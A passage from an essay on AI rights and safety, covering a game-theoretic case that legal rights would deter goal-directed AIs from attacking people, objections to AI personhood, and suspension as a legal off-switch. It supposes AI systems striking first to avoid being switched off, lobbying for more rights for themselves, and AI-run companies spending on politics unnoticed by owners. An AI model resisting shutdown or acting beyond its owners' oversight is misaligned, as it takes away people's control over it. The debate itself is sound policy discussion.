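### Rights as a way to keep the peace

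Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for AI rights on quite different grounds. They expect companies to build systems that pursue long-term goals of their own, many of which people won't share. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, the people by switching the machine off and the machine by disabling the people. Here are some made-up payoffs for one such encounter, with the machine's first:

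| | People leave it alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Machine attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1 each instead of 3. The right to make contracts, own property and sue would let them trade repeatedly instead, and a machine that could rely on future payment would have something to lose by attacking. Over ten rounds, continued trade earns each side 30. A side that attacks in the first round gets 5, then at best 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 14.

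This argument fails if AI systems have no goals. Paying an agent makes little sense if it wants nothing beyond its current task, and there is little evidence that today's models have lasting aims. The argument also assumes that neither side can win outright. If the machine could take everything at small risk, the 5 in the table would have to be much larger, and trade would no longer be the better choice. The proposal therefore suits a fairly narrow range of machines, those that have their own aims but are not powerful enough to do without people.

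### The "rights monster"

Anthony Aguirre, whose proposals for keeping AI a tool came up earlier, and the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel think that granting AI any rights is dangerous. In their November 2026 paper, they distinguish *natural* persons (human beings), who have rights because of what they are, from *juristic* persons (such as companies), which have rights because this is convenient for everyone else. Pope Innocent IV made a similar distinction in about 1250, when he explained that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*, a fictional person, but denied that these were the same as the rights of people with souls.

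Hoel and Aguirre argue against natural personhood on the grounds that rights like ours belong to a conscious being that lasts over time and can suffer or be happy. They think today's networks are unlikely to be conscious. Even if they were, one model may be running thousands of conversations at once, and it is unclear which of these would be the person. This second argument is useful because it doesn't depend on settling what consciousness is. Anyone who wants to give "Claude" a right has to explain whether the right belongs to the weights, one session or all the sessions together.

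Opponents of juristic personhood for AI mainly argue from what they expect it to lead to. Hoel (2026) points out in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that American companies have acquired many of the rights of people over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and argues that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". Unlike a company, an AI can argue for more rights for itself, and people readily sympathise with it. If AIs got the vote, copies of them could soon outnumber human voters.

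"Inherits" is too strong. A human manager who spends a company's money on a campaign uses the company's right without acquiring one, and the owner can dismiss the manager. The same would be true of an agent in Delaware, where the owner chooses it, but the owner has to notice what the agent is doing. If one owner had hundreds of AI-run companies and read none of their accounts, agents could spend a good deal of money on politics without any person deciding how. The danger then comes from inattentive owners at least as much as from personhood, and it could arise in an ordinary company whose director approves whatever an agent suggests.

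Nobody can yet say whether a few limited rights would lead to many more. Companies have gained rights over time, but after centuries they still can't vote. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that AIs be registered, and that courts be able to read the reasons for AIs' decisions, so that nobody can use an AI as a shield against liability. The British group of 2010 also wanted a person to be responsible for every robot. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, share the worry that AIs could be used as shields, but they go further and deny that machines are the kind of thing that can have rights or lack them.

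Other opponents of AI rights, including Bengio, Harari, Suleyman and Tegmark, fear that a machine with a right to exist would be hard to switch off legally. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that rights and safety can coexist, because under American law even a human being's most basic rights have to be balanced against the protection of others. They argue that permanently deleting an AI might be hard to justify if it were a person, but suspending it would not be, provided that someone saved its weights and current state and periodically reviewed the suspension.

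Whether this is safe depends largely on when the review takes place. If a court had to hear both sides before anyone could suspend OpenAI's agents, the process would have been far too slow to protect Hugging Face. American courts already let officials seize spoiled food before a hearing, and the same sequence could work for suspending an AI.
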